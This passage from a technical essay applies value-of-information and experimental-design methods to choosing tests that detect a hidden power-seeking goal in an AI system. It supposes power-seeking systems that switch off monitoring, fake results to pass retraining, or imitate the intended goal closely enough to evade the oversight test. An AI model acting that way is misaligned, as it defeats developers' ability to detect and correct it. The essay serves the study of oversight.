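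The grading test's value stays at 0.69 until L reaches about 1,243, then climbs, overtaking the oversight test again at about 3,190. At these stakes, the test is useful when it flags a system. In the example, a power-seeking system fakes results in only 10% of runs, so a system caught faking is probably just approval-seeking. A flag lowers the probability of power-seeking from 1% to 0.24%, which is low enough to justify retraining as long as L is below 8,100.

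A developer should be wary of using the grading test this way. It clears a system of a serious suspicion because the system did something wrong, and it relies on power-seeking systems protecting their reputation. A power-seeking system that worked out the rule could fake a result, go through retraining and end up in use.

The prior has a similar effect. When L is 1,000, one oversight run is worth about 5.3 if the prior probability of power-seeking is 3%. If the prior is 25%, one run of either test is worth nothing because no single result could change the decision.

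### When one run is worth nothing but several are not

Suppose L is 10,000. Without testing, the developer withholds the system, with an expected loss of 19.8, and both tests have a value of zero. Someone who scores one run at a time would conclude that testing is pointless and withhold the system.

Two oversight runs can be worth doing even when one could not change the decision. At this L, retraining becomes the better decision if the probability of power-seeking falls below about 0.19%. One clean run lowers it from 1% to 0.42%, so withholding is still better. A second clean run lowers it to 0.18%, which makes retraining better. Weighted by the probability of two clean results, the loss is 17.08 for retraining and 17.87 for withholding, so the pair of runs is worth 0.79.

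The first run does bring the developer closer to the threshold, but one-step scoring misses this because it assumes the developer must decide immediately afterwards. The table gives the value of several independent runs of the same test, with L still at 10,000.

| Number of runs | Grading test | Oversight test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.43 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 5.60 | 9.55 |
| 4 | 7.06 | 12.59 |
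| 5 | 7.12 | 13.37 |

The third oversight run adds 8.8, more than all the others together. The grading test scores higher with two runs, for the dubious reason above, and the oversight test scores higher with three or more. No number of grading runs could be worth more than 7.8, because the grading test can at best show for certain whether the system seeks approval.

Radner and Stiglitz described this pattern in 1984, when they pointed out that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures the amount. With a measure Whitmeyer considers natural, information has diminishing returns from the start, and the first small amount has positive value in any non-trivial decision. But a developer pays for tests by the run, and in this example the returns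 from additional runs first increase and then diminish.

Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, ran into this problem while tuning industrial imaging machines. One-step scoring almost never selected a highly uncertain setting for measurement, even when enough measurements would probably have shown it to be the best. They reproduced the failure with two items. One is worth 0.5 for certain, and the other is worth 1 if its quality exceeds a threshold (a probability of about 16%) and otherwise nothing. Measurements are very noisy, and each subtracts a small amount from the payoff. The one-step rule takes none and picks the safe item, although several measurements in a row would raise the expected payoff by more than they subtract. Here too, the third measurement adds the most.

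Their remedy, the *blinkered* rule, scores each item by the best value, after costs, that measuring that item alone any number of times could achieve. It then measures the highest-scoring item once and recalculates the scores. In simulations with two items and a budget of five measurements, the blinkered rule beat one-step scoring in 15 of 16 settings and matched it in the other. The largest gain was 0.30 on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. With four items, the blinkered rule did slightly worse than one-step scoring in two settings.

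A developer could use the same rule to score blocks of runs, but the length of the blocks can change which test comes first. When L is 10,000, a developer who looked two runs ahead would start with the grading test, and one who looked five runs ahead would start with the oversight test.

The exact method works backwards from the last run. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies it to AI agents that can check a stored memory before acting on it. Leaving out that work's limits on risk, the recursion is

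lowest expected loss = min { loss of deciding now, min over tests [cost of the test + average lowest expected loss after its outcome] }

With a budget of two runs, a small cost per run and an L of 10,000, the best plan under the recursion starts with the grading test. If the result is clean, the developer withholds the system and skips the second run. If there is a flag, the developer repeats the test and retrains only after a second flag. This plan saves 5.43, the same as always running the test twice, but uses an average of 1.4 runs.

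*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains that practitioners have long relied on one-step scores because the exact method has to consider every possible sequence of observations. The paper proposes an approximation based on the statistical properties of large samples. The running example is small enough for a computer to solve exactly. If the runs are independent, only the number of flags and clean results in each test matters, which leaves 10,626 cases for a plan of up to 20 runs. With dozens of tests, the number of cases grows far too fast for an exact calculation.

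### When the flag rate is wrong

A test can't have negative value if the probabilities are right, because the developer can always ignore the result, but it can do harm if they are wrong. Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, distinguish the model the experimenter will use to analyse the results from the model used to average the losses when choosing the experiment. People usually treat the two as one. Overstall and McGree prove that analysing the results with a different model from the one that generated them can't lower the expected loss, and generally raises it.

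Suppose the developer assumes the 60% flag rate when interpreting oversight runs, and so withholds the system after a flag and retrains it after a clean result. If the true rate for power-seeking systems is f, and L is 1,000, the test is worth 10 f − 0.93, which is 5.07 at 60%, 1.07 at 20% and −0.43 at 5%. At 5%, flags give the developer no information but still lead it to shelve good systems.

The test breaks even at a true flag rate of 9.3%. Under the logarithmic score in the previous section, one run did harm whenever that rate was below about 27%. Between these rates, the test makes the developer's stated probabilities worse on average but still improves the decision. If the developer splits the dangerous hypothesis as before, assigning a 30% chance that the test doesn't work on power-seeking systems, one run is worth 3.4, still about five times as much as the grading test.

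### Information gain as a special case

For any set of probabilities, the loss table gives a lowest achievable expected loss:

h(p) = minₐ Σᵢ pᵢ ℓ(a, i)

Statisticians call this a *generalised entropy*, because it measures how much harm the remaining uncertainty does. In the running example it is 11.2 before testing, and a test's value is the average amount by which the test lowers it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea from David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how much they reduce expected loss, through Lindley, who used Shannon entropy, to Morris DeGroot, who extended entropy to arbitrary loss functions.

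Shannon entropy is the special case for the forecaster described earlier. The forecaster's only decision is to announce a probability for each goal, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the true goal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies how much an AI's advice helps a human decision-maker, likewise shows that with logarithmic loss a signal's value equals its information gain.

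Three losses give three different comparisons of the same two tests:

| Loss | Uncertainty before testing | Value of grading test | Value of oversight test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss, in bits | 1.04 | 0.509 | 0.016 |
| 1 for naming the wrong goal, 0 for the right one | 0.40 | 0.291 | 0 |
| The loss table | 11.2 | 0.69 | 5.07 |

The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. Logarithmic loss treats all the goals alike. The penalty for giving power-seeking a probability of 1% when it is the true goal is the same as the penalty for giving the intended goal 1% when that is the true goal. Choosing tests by information gain in effect means using this loss.

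Generalised entropy also shows why a test can be informative and still worthless. On a graph with the probability of power-seeking along the bottom, the expected loss of each decision is a straight line. The lowest achievable loss follows whichever line is lowest, so it bends only where the best decision changes. A test with two possible results replaces the prior with one of two posteriors, which average out to the prior. The average loss falls if the posteriors lie on either side of a bend, and stays the same if they lie on the same straight stretch. Shannon entropy curves everywhere, so it gives a positive score to any test that shifts the probabilities, even one that can't change the decision.

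### Choosing data by the loss it prevents

The calculation is harder when the decision is a number or a whole prediction, because finding the best decision after each outcome then requires a separate search. In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) remove that search for a large class of losses. They study active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled so that it can learn from fewer of them.

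The class consists of weighted *Bregman divergences*, which measure the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangents. Squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence both belong to it. For these losses, the best decision is always a weighted average of the possible truths, so the program can compute it directly. With the loss w(z)(z − a)², for instance, where z is the truth, a is the prediction and w(z) is how much accuracy matters at z, the generalised entropy is

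average weight × variance of z, after multiplying each probability by w(z) and rescaling

Huang and colleagues first tried this on an artificial curve, weighting errors by w(z) = eᶻ so that they counted more where the curve was higher. Each run started with 3 labelled points and added 25 more. One method chose points to reduce ordinary squared error, and the other to reduce weighted squared error.

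| How the program chose points | Ordinary error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Choosing points by the weighted loss cut the weighted error by a third, but it did so by neglecting the curve outside the important region. The ordinary error was more than four times as high as with the ordinary criterion, and higher than with random points.

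The matched criterion also did best on three real datasets, about concrete, yacht hulls and house prices. Huang and colleagues then tested the criteria on the house-price data with an asymmetric loss that penalizes large overestimates much more than underestimates. Each criterion again did best on the loss it was matched to, often by a factor of about ten.

Their classification experiments are closer to the developer's problem. In three datasets, they weighted errors on two of the classes 50 times as heavily as errors on the others, and started with five labelled examples per class. The weighted criterion selected more examples from the important classes for labelling and achieved a lower weighted loss. But the test set had the same number of examples from every class, so the experiments don't show how well the criterion works for a class that is both important and rare.

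They also score one step at a time, which they acknowledge is not optimal. This approach worked well in their experiments, where nearly every label improves the predictions a little. But the decision to release or withhold a system has sharp thresholds, so one-step scores are more likely to get stuck at zero.

### Learning the tests and the decisions together

Looking further ahead means planning the whole sequence of tests and the final decision at once. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, train two neural networks to do this. The design network chooses the next experiment from the results so far, and the action network makes the final decision from all the results. Training repeats the following steps:

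1. Draw a possible truth from the prior.
2. Simulate the experiments that the design network chooses.
3. Let the action network decide, and calculate the loss given the truth.
4. Adjust both networks slightly to reduce that loss.

The method doesn't need to compute a posterior, which is often the hardest part. Because the loss comes only at the end, the design network can learn to choose an experiment that is useless alone but valuable together with later ones.

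Rossa and colleagues compared their method with others that train the design network to maximise information gain. They gave those methods an action network too, trained to make the best decisions from the data the fixed design network collected. One task was to recognise a handwritten digit from five small, noisy patches of the image.

| Method | What it chooses patches for | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
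| Action-BED | Low loss in naming the digit | 97.4% |
| iDAD | Information about the digit | 95.1% |
| ALINE | Information about the digit (adapted for this task) | 91.6% |
| DAD | Information about the whole image | 81.8% |
| Random patches | Nothing | 71.4% |

DAD scored about 13 percentage points below the related method iDAD because it learned about details of the image that don't help to identify the digit. Action-BED's smaller lead over iDAD probably has another cause, since the loss in this task is logarithmic and the two methods therefore have the same goal in theory. Action-BED seems to be easier to train. It also took 9 minutes of computing, compared with 12 for iDAD and 357 for ALINE.

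In another task, the networks applied forces to a simulated pendulum to estimate its physical properties. When some properties mattered more than others, the version of Action-BED trained on the weighted error had a weighted error of 3.5 thousandths, compared with 4.9 for the version trained on ordinary error and 4.4 for DAD. Its ordinary error was higher, at 9.8 compared with 6.0. In a search for two hidden signal sources, ALINE had less than half of Action-BED's squared error but used about 2.5 times as much computing.

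Rossa and colleagues also paired the action network from one version with the design network from another, and performance dropped substantially. An action network learns to interpret results from the experiments its own design network chooses, so results from other experiments can mislead it. A developer who changes the tests but keeps the same rule for interpreting results could be misled in the same way.

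Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, start their design network from a model already trained to make predictions from small tables of data. The network needs up to 100 times fewer simulated training examples than earlier methods. To make training more stable, they reward each step for its immediate improvement, which gives up some ability to plan ahead.

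Neither method is necessary for three goals and two tests, because the calculations can be done by hand. They could help if each test had many adjustable settings. But the networks learn from simulated systems, so a wrong flag rate for power-seeking would cause errors in their results, just as it does in the developer's own calculations.

### Looking at the worst losses

The average loss can be low even when a rare loss would be disastrous, so some researchers have looked at the tail of the possible losses instead. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. If a person puts a vase in the middle of a table, the robot may conclude that vases belong in the middle, that they can go anywhere on the table, or that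 they belong above a cup. The robot can ask for another demonstration, and has to choose the situation in which the person gives it.

The method, ActiveVaR, draws many reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far and picks the behaviour that is best under the most probable one. For each situation, it calculates how much this behaviour would lose under each of the other reward functions. It then takes a high percentile of these losses, usually the 95th, which financial analysts call the *value at risk*. The robot asks about the situation where this figure is highest, and keeps asking until the figure is below a chosen limit in every situation.

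In small grid worlds, ActiveVaR reduced the robot's losses faster than random questions or an older method based on entropy. In one world with few informative places to ask, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss close to zero. When people criticised the robot's own attempts, a method based on information gain learned more per question than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

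A percentile of the loss can leave out the dangerous hypothesis. If the developer in the running example retrains the system, the loss has a 99% chance of being 0 or 2 and a 1% chance of being 1,000. The 95th percentile is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 if the disaster were a million times as bad. Only percentiles above the 99th would reflect the disaster.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different weakness. The situation with the worst possible loss isn't always the best one to ask about. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between two actions worth +2 and −2, then between two worth +10 and −10, without knowing which is which. ActiveVaR asks about the first choice, because a robot that starts there can get both wrong. If later rewards count for 90% of immediate ones, the robot's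 expected loss is initially 10.5. Asking about the first choice reduces it to 9.5, while asking about the second reduces it to 1.

They also show that the older entropy method can select a question about a situation where the robot already knows what to do. One action there is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the answer would reveal the exact reward without changing the robot's choice.

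Bajgar and colleagues' own method, PAC-EIG, still measures information in bits, but counts only information about the robot's mistakes. It classifies each of the robot's choices as correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each alternative, then selects the question expected to reveal the most about those classifications. A version that gives more weight to situations the robot often reaches did clearly better than ActiveVaR in a grid world with two starting points, reaching zero loss within 50 questions. In a world where the robot could start anywhere, the two methods did about equally well.

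Unlike ActiveVaR, their method comes with a guarantee. After a limited expected number of questions, the robot's loss will be below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments used a δ of 0.1, so the guarantee would permit a 1% chance of a disaster of any size. A developer worried about a hypothesis with a 1% prior would need a δ below 0.01. The limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/δ, so lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.005 would make the limit 20 times as high.

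## Weighting hypotheses or pairs when a full decision analysis is too hard

With three goals, three decisions and two tests, calculating the value of a test takes a few lines of arithmetic. A developer with forty goal hypotheses and a dozen possible decisions may be unable to fill in the whole loss table, or to work out the best decision after every set of results. The developer could instead keep one of the simpler scoring rules and add a consequence weight. The weight can apply to each hypothesis, to each pair of hypotheses in a rule that sums over pairs, or to each pair in a rule that uses only the worst-separated pair.

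In the running example, the oversight test has a value of 5.07 and the grading test has a value of 0.69, but the obvious version of each of the three shortcuts favours the grading test. All three shortcuts can be fixed, but they need different fixes.

### Weighting a hypothesis

Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gives goal i a probability of aᵢ loses −log₂ aᵢ if that goal is the true one. To make some goals matter more, multiply that loss by a weight wᵢ. The expected loss is then

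−Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ log₂ aᵢ = W × (−Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ aᵢ), where W = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ and qᵢ = pᵢ wᵢ / W

The qᵢ add up to 1, so they are a second set of probabilities, with the important goals inflated. The expected loss is lowest when the forecaster announces exactly these, and it then equals W × H(q). The same calculation applies after a test, because weighting the probabilities before or after the update gives the same result. So

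value of a test under weighted logarithmic loss = W × (expected information gain with q as the prior)

W is the same for every test, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for every loss in the class they study, weighting the loss is equivalent to using an unweighted loss with a different prior and the same outcome probabilities under each hypothesis.

Suppose the developer gives power-seeking a weight of 100, the ratio between the losses of 1,000 and 10 in the loss table, and gives the other goals a weight of 1. Multiplying the prior probabilities by these weights gives 0.60, 0.39 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 1.99, gives an inflated prior of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. With this prior, the information gain is 0.353 bits for the grading test and 0.281 bits for the oversight test. The grading test still has the higher information gain, but the ratio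 between the two has fallen from 32 to about 1.3.

Raising the weight hardly helps. At a weight of 1,000, the scores are 0.084 and 0.083. The oversight test goes ahead only at a weight of about 1,800, which inflates the prior for power-seeking to 95%. Its lead stays below 1% at any higher weight.

The trouble is that the forecaster wants to give power-seeking a high probability when it is the system's true goal, and doesn't care which other goal loses probability. A clean grading result makes approval-seeking much less likely, which raises the probability of power-seeking from 1% to 1.5%. The forecaster gains from that, but the developer gains little because the intended goal is still 60 times as likely as power-seeking.

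We can fix this by merging the intended goal and approval-seeking into one hypothesis, "not power-seeking", before scoring the tests. Its flag rates are the averages for the two goals: 41.5% in the grading test and 5% in the oversight test. With a weight of 100, the oversight test now leads by 0.281 to 0.099. It leads even without the weight, by 0.016 to 0.0035, so the merging matters more than the weight. The drawback is that the score no longer reflects whether the system seeks approval, and knowing that is worth up to 1.2 in the loss table.

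The inflated prior is only for choosing tests. A developer who also used it to interpret the results would estimate the probability of power-seeking at 92% instead of 10.8% after one oversight flag, and at 30% instead of 0.42% after one clean result.

Huang and colleagues warn of a related mistake when a program learns its predictions from data. Someone might put the weights into the program's training instead of into the score for choosing data. This would change the prior as intended, but it would also change the program's predictions for each new observation. For example, if a developer gives dangerous systems extra weight when training a program to predict flag rates, the predicted rates may shift too.

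### Weighting pairs in a sum

A weight on a hypothesis can't express that one confusion is worse than another. A weight on a pair can, and statisticians have a criterion with a place for such weights. Braess and Dette (2013), in *Optimal Discriminating Designs for Several Competing Regression Models*, build on the *T-criterion*, which Atkinson and Fedorov proposed in 1975. It is meant for models that predict a number, such as a patient's response to a dose of a drug. The experimenter assumes that model i is true, with known parameters, and lets the rival model j adjust its own parameters to imitate i as closely as it can. The separation is the squared gap that remains:

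Tᵢⱼ = min over the parameters of j of Σₓ ξ(x) [prediction of i at x − prediction of j at x]²

Here ξ(x) is the share of observations that the experimenter takes at x. For several models, Braess and Dette maximise the weighted sum

T = Σ vᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ, over all ordered pairs of models

The experimenter chooses the weights vᵢⱼ, which are non-negative and add up to 1. With three models there are six terms, because "j imitates i" and "i imitates j" are different comparisons. A weight of zero removes a comparison. For instance, to find the degree of a polynomial, an experimenter may compare only the quadratic model with the linear and the cubic with the quadratic.

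The imitation step suits hidden goals well. Suppose "power-seeking" covers every system that switches off the monitoring in 5% to 90% of runs. A power-seeking system that does so in 5% of runs imitates the intended goal perfectly, so the oversight test has a separation of zero. Under the criterion, the developer should then look for a test in which even the most patient power-seeking system would behave differently.

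The minimisation also makes the criterion hard to compute. Braess and Dette report that existing methods had mostly handled one or two comparisons and could fail with more. Their algorithm found efficient designs for a set of four dose-response models in fewer than ten steps.

For flags and clean results, the Box-Hill score is a more natural starting point because it is already a sum over pairs of hypotheses. The version in the table multiplies each pair's term by the loss from mistaking one hypothesis for the other, using the larger loss where the two directions differ.

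| Pair | Product of priors | Pair cost | Contribution, grading test | Contribution, oversight test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and approval-seeking | 0.234 | 10 | 11.87 | 0 |
| Intended and power-seeking | 0.006 | 1,000 | 0 | 15.95 |
| Approval-seeking and power-seeking | 0.0039 | 1,000 | 19.78 | 10.37 |
| Total | | | 31.65 | 26.32 |

The grading test still scores higher. Most of its score comes from separating approval-seeking from power-seeking, a pair with a cost of 1,000. But it doesn't separate the intended goal from power-seeking at all, and confusing those two is the mistake most likely to put a power-seeking system into use. Because the pair scores are summed, a good result on one pair makes up for a zero on another. Using a separate cost for each direction narrows the gap, but the grading test still leads by 17.2 to 16.6.

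The sum causes a worse problem when the developer divides up a budget of runs in advance. Each extra run of a test adds the same amount to the total, so the total is always highest when every run goes to the test with the higher score. With pair costs of 1,000, all 20 runs go to the grading test, and the plan is worth about 1.2. If the two large costs are above about 1,816, all 20 go to the oversight test, and the plan is worth just under 10. No pair cost leads the developer to mix the two tests, although a mixture is worth more than either of these plans.

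Recalculating the score after every run avoids this. If the first grading run comes back clean, the weighted score for the next run is 40.1 for the oversight test and 8.2 for the grading test, so the developer switches to the oversight test. Under plain information gain, the developer switched only after two clean grading runs. A developer who weights pairs in a sum should therefore choose tests one at a time and update the probabilities after each one.

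### Protecting the worst-separated pair

A *max-min criterion* scores each plan on the pair it separates worst, and selects the plan with the highest score. A good result on one pair therefore can't make up for a zero on another. Braess and Dette report that Atkinson and Fedorov used a rule of this kind for several models in 1975, picking one model as the reference and maximising the smallest separation between it and any rival.

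A max-min rule needs a measure of separation that adds up over runs and relates to the chance of error. One such measure is the *Chernoff information*:

C = max over α between 0 and 1 of −ln Σ_y Pᵢ(y)^α Pⱼ(y)^(1−α)

If the developer runs a test n times and decides between hypotheses i and j as well as possible, the sum of the two error probabilities falls roughly as e^(−nC). C is 0.511 for the two pairs that the grading test separates, 0.240 for the two that the oversight test separates, and 0 for any pair that a test can't separate. With more than two hypotheses, the smallest C of any pair determines how fast the total error falls in the long run, which is a good reason to look at the worst pair.

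The plan divides 20 runs between the two tests. Both tests separate approval-seeking from power-seeking, so that pair is never the worst separated. The plan's score is the smaller of 0.511 × (grading runs) and 0.240 × (oversight runs). Without any weights, the best split is 7 grading runs and 13 oversight runs.

A developer might try to protect the dangerous pair further by multiplying its separation by 1,000 and that of the intended goal and approval-seeking by 10, but this has the opposite effect. After a single oversight run, the dangerous pair scores 1,000 × 0.240 = 240. The less dangerous pair scores only 10 × 0.511 × 19 = 97 after nineteen grading runs. Because its score is still lower, the rule assigns every remaining run to it. The result is 19 grading runs and 1 oversight run, the same plan that had a 40% chance of missing a power-seeking system.

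In a max-min rule, a large multiplier makes a pair look safe. To protect a pair, the developer has to divide its separation by the amount it needs. For any two hypotheses, the expected loss from confusing them is at most

mᵢⱼ × e^(−Sᵢⱼ), where mᵢⱼ is the larger of pⱼ cᵢⱼ and pᵢ cⱼᵢ

Sᵢⱼ is the plan's separation of the pair, which is the number of runs times C when only one test separates it, and cᵢⱼ is still the loss from treating i as true when j is. To keep this loss below a tolerance τ, the plan needs a separation of at least

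rᵢⱼ = ln(mᵢⱼ / τ)

The rule is then to maximise the smallest Sᵢⱼ / rᵢⱼ, leaving out any pair for which mᵢⱼ is already below τ.

In the running example, m is 3.9 for the intended goal and approval-seeking, 12 for the intended goal and power-seeking, and 10 for approval-seeking and power-seeking. If the developer will tolerate an expected loss of 0.1 from each confusion, the required separations are 3.7, 4.8 and 4.6. The best split is now 6 grading runs and 14 oversight runs. The last column of the table gives each plan's value under the full loss table, where the maximum is 11.2.

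| What the developer does with each pair's separation | Grading runs | Oversight runs | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by the pair cost | 19 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Leaves it as it is | 7 | 13 | 11.1 |
| Divides it by the separation required | 6 | 14 | 11.1 |

Dividing makes little difference here, because the required separations are fairly similar. It matters more when the stakes differ by many orders of magnitude or when the list includes pairs that hardly need separating.

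The ratio also shows whether the budget is large enough. For the plan with 6 grading runs and 14 oversight runs, the smallest ratio is 0.70, so the plan falls short of the requirement. Meeting it would take 8 grading runs and 20 oversight runs. But the bound is cautious. The exact expected loss remaining after the smaller plan is about 0.11 for all confusions together.

The main weakness of a max-min rule is that it can assign nearly the whole testing budget to a pair of hypotheses that the available tests can barely distinguish, with little gain. This happens when the predicted results for two high-stakes hypotheses differ by only a percentage point on every test. The developer should set such a pair aside and look for a better test.

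### Costs and long-run error rates

The required separation grows only with the logarithm of the loss from a confusion. If that loss rises tenfold, whether from 10 to 100 or from a million to ten million, the developer needs about 2.3 more units of separation, or ten more oversight runs. The size of a fixed loss therefore affects how many runs the developer needs before the expected loss is acceptable, but not the long-run rate at which the expected loss falls.

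A recent theorem may seem to contradict this. Kelbert and Kalimulina (2026), in *Weighted Chernoff Information and Optimal Loss Exponent in Context-Sensitive Hypothesis Testing*, multiply the loss from a wrong decision by a weight and find that the long-run rate does change. Their *weighted Chernoff information* is

C_w = max over α of −ln Σ_y φ(y) Pᵢ(y)^α Pⱼ(y)^(1−α)

The lowest achievable total loss after n observations provably behaves like e^(−n C_w), where C_w is the smallest value for any pair when there are several hypotheses.

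Their weight φ depends on what the experimenter observes, not on which hypothesis is true. One of their examples is a mobile phone that moves through areas of strong signal, weak signal and no signal, where observations made without a signal should count for less. The theorem assumes that the weight for a series of observations is the product of the weights for each one. A developer representing a thousandfold harm this way over five runs would need a φ of about 4 per run. Over ten runs, the same φ would represent a millionfold harm. With a constant φ of 4, C_w for the oversight test would be 0.24 − 1.39 = −1.15, so the weighted loss would grow with every run even as the evidence improved.

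The result is therefore useful when the outcomes differ in importance, but it doesn't bring the loss table into the choice of tests. Kelbert and Kalimulina also show that the weight φ doesn't change the best decision. The experimenter should still choose whichever hypothesis makes the observations more probable, because φ multiplies both sides of the comparison equally.

### Cutting edges between decisions

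Another approach builds the decisions into the structure of the problem. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, call their algorithm EC², for *equivalence class edge cutting*. In its basic form, each hypothesis predicts every test outcome with certainty. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the hypotheses into classes, so that all the hypotheses in a class call for the same decision.
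2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, and give it a weight equal to the product of their priors.
3. For each test, work out the total weight of the edges it can be expected to cut. An outcome cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.
4. Run the test that cuts the most expected weight per unit of cost, and remove the edges that its outcome cuts.
5. Repeat until no edges are left. All the remaining hypotheses then call for the same decision.

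Hypotheses in the same class have no edge between them, so telling them apart adds nothing to a test's score. Generalized binary search does count such distinctions, and Golovin and colleagues give an example where this can lead it to run many more tests than necessary. There are n equally probable hypotheses and n tests, and each test is positive under exactly one hypothesis. The first n − 1 hypotheses call for one decision and the last calls for another, so the last test alone is enough to choose the right decision. Binary search scores all the tests equally, because each separates one hypothesis from all the others. It may run them in order until one is positive, which takes n/2 tests on average.

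With n = 100, that is 50 tests instead of 1. EC² draws 99 edges, all from the last hypothesis. The last test cuts all 99 whatever the outcome. Any other test cuts one edge if the result is negative and all 99 if it is positive, which happens 1% of the time. That averages about 2 edges, so EC² picks the right test immediately.

Counting only information about the decision isn't enough to fix binary search. In an example from Golovin and colleagues, scaled here to 1,024 possible decisions, each decision has two versions, and each version is a separate hypothesis. One test shows which version is true but gives no information about the decision. Ten more tests each reveal one binary digit of the right decision's number, but in one version the digits are flipped, so these tests are useless without the first. Together, the eleven tests identify the decision. A rule that looks one step ahead gives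 each of them a score of zero, whether it scores information about the decision or the value of the test. At best it checks the decisions one by one, which takes about 512 tests on average. EC² gives the version test a high score, because ruling out one hypothesis in every class cuts three quarters of the edges.

EC² comes with a guarantee. Golovin and colleagues prove that

expected cost of testing with EC² ≤ (2 ln(1/p_min) + 1) × lowest possible expected cost

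where p_min is the smallest prior of any hypothesis. The bound concerns the average cost of testing and doesn't limit the worst case. With a p_min of 1%, EC² can cost at most about 10 times as much as the best strategy, and with one in a million, about 29 times.

The proof depends on a property called *adaptive submodularity*, which means the expected benefit of a test never increases as other results come in. A test that looks poor now can't become valuable later, so a rule for choosing tests can safely look only one step ahead. The value of a test lacks this property, since one oversight run was worthless alone but two together were useful.

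### Noise and cost weights

The tests in the running example are noisy and rarely rule out any hypothesis. To handle such tests, Golovin and colleagues treat each combination of a hypothesis and a full set of results as a separate hypothesis, and group these combinations by the decision the developer would make after seeing all the results. The guarantee still holds, but p_min is now the probability of the least likely combination. For a pool of 15 grading runs and 5 oversight runs, that is about 10⁻²², and the guarantee becomes a factor of 102, which is uninformative because the full pool has only 20 runs.

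A faster version, called EffECXtive, scores a test by how much the test is expected to raise the sum of the hypotheses' squared probabilities. Golovin and colleagues tried it on 1,000 simulated people whose choices between lotteries followed one of four economic theories. It identified the right theory more often than information gain did, while generalized binary search and the one-step value of a test did worse than random choice. When the parameters of the theories were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive. But in the running example, EffECXtive's score is 0.294 for the grading test and 0.0009 for the oversight test, because squaring makes a 1% probability count for even less.

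*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) shows that an obvious way of handling noise can rank a coin toss above an informative test. The method multiplies an edge's weight by the probability of the outcome under each of its two hypotheses, instead of cutting the edge. In the paper's example, a coin toss is expected to remove 0.18 of the edge weight, while a perfectly reliable test that identifies one of three hypotheses removes only 0.112.

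Their own algorithm, ECED, avoids this by reducing a hypothesis's weight only when the outcome isn't the most probable one under that hypothesis, and by subtracting an allowance so that an uninformative test scores zero. They prove that ECED is competitive with the best strategy when tests have two outcomes and the rate of unexpected outcomes is the same under every hypothesis. That rate is 10% under every hypothesis for the grading test, but for the oversight test it is 5% for harmless systems and 40% for power-seeking ones, so the oversight test doesn't meet the second condition.

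All these methods use the loss table only to sort hypotheses into classes. A mistake with a loss of 1,000 and a mistake with a loss of 2 each produce an edge whose weight depends only on the priors. In the running example, ECED's initial score is 0.214 for the grading test and 0.017 for the oversight test.

Multiplying each edge's weight by its pair cost narrows the gap to 8.0 against 3.8, but the proofs no longer apply. Golovin and colleagues first prove adaptive submodularity for equal priors, then extend it to other priors by replacing each hypothesis with a number of identical copies proportional to its prior. The number of edges between two groups of copies is the product of the group sizes, so the weights have to be products of priors, and an arbitrary pair cost doesn't fit this construction.

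A small example shows that adaptive submodularity itself can fail. Suppose three rare hypotheses have priors of 0.01 each, a common one has 0.97, and all four call for different decisions. Confusing the first two rare hypotheses carries a loss of 1,000, and any other confusion carries a loss of 1. One test flags only the third rare hypothesis. At the start, this test is expected to cut a weight of 0.011, because it will almost certainly come back clean and leave the high-loss edge in place. If another result then rules out the common hypothesis, the chance of a flag rises to one in three and the expected cut rises to 0.034. Adaptive submodularity forbids such an increase. With all losses equal to 1, the expected cut would have fallen from 0.010 to 0.0002.

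Some other guarantee might still hold for edges weighted by cost, but neither Golovin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues provide one, so the question is best treated as open. Weights on hypotheses are easier to justify. A developer can run EC² with the inflated prior q and the original proof still applies, but the guarantee is then about the average cost of testing under q rather than under the developer's real beliefs.

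*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) offers a different way to account for losses from wrong decisions. Its algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting, allows several decisions to be good enough for a hypothesis, whereas EC² allows exactly one. It stops testing once a single decision is good enough for every remaining hypothesis. It replaces each edge in EC² with a group of k hypotheses for which no single decision is good enough. The guarantee becomes k ln(1/p_min) + 1, which matches the bound for EC² when k is 2.

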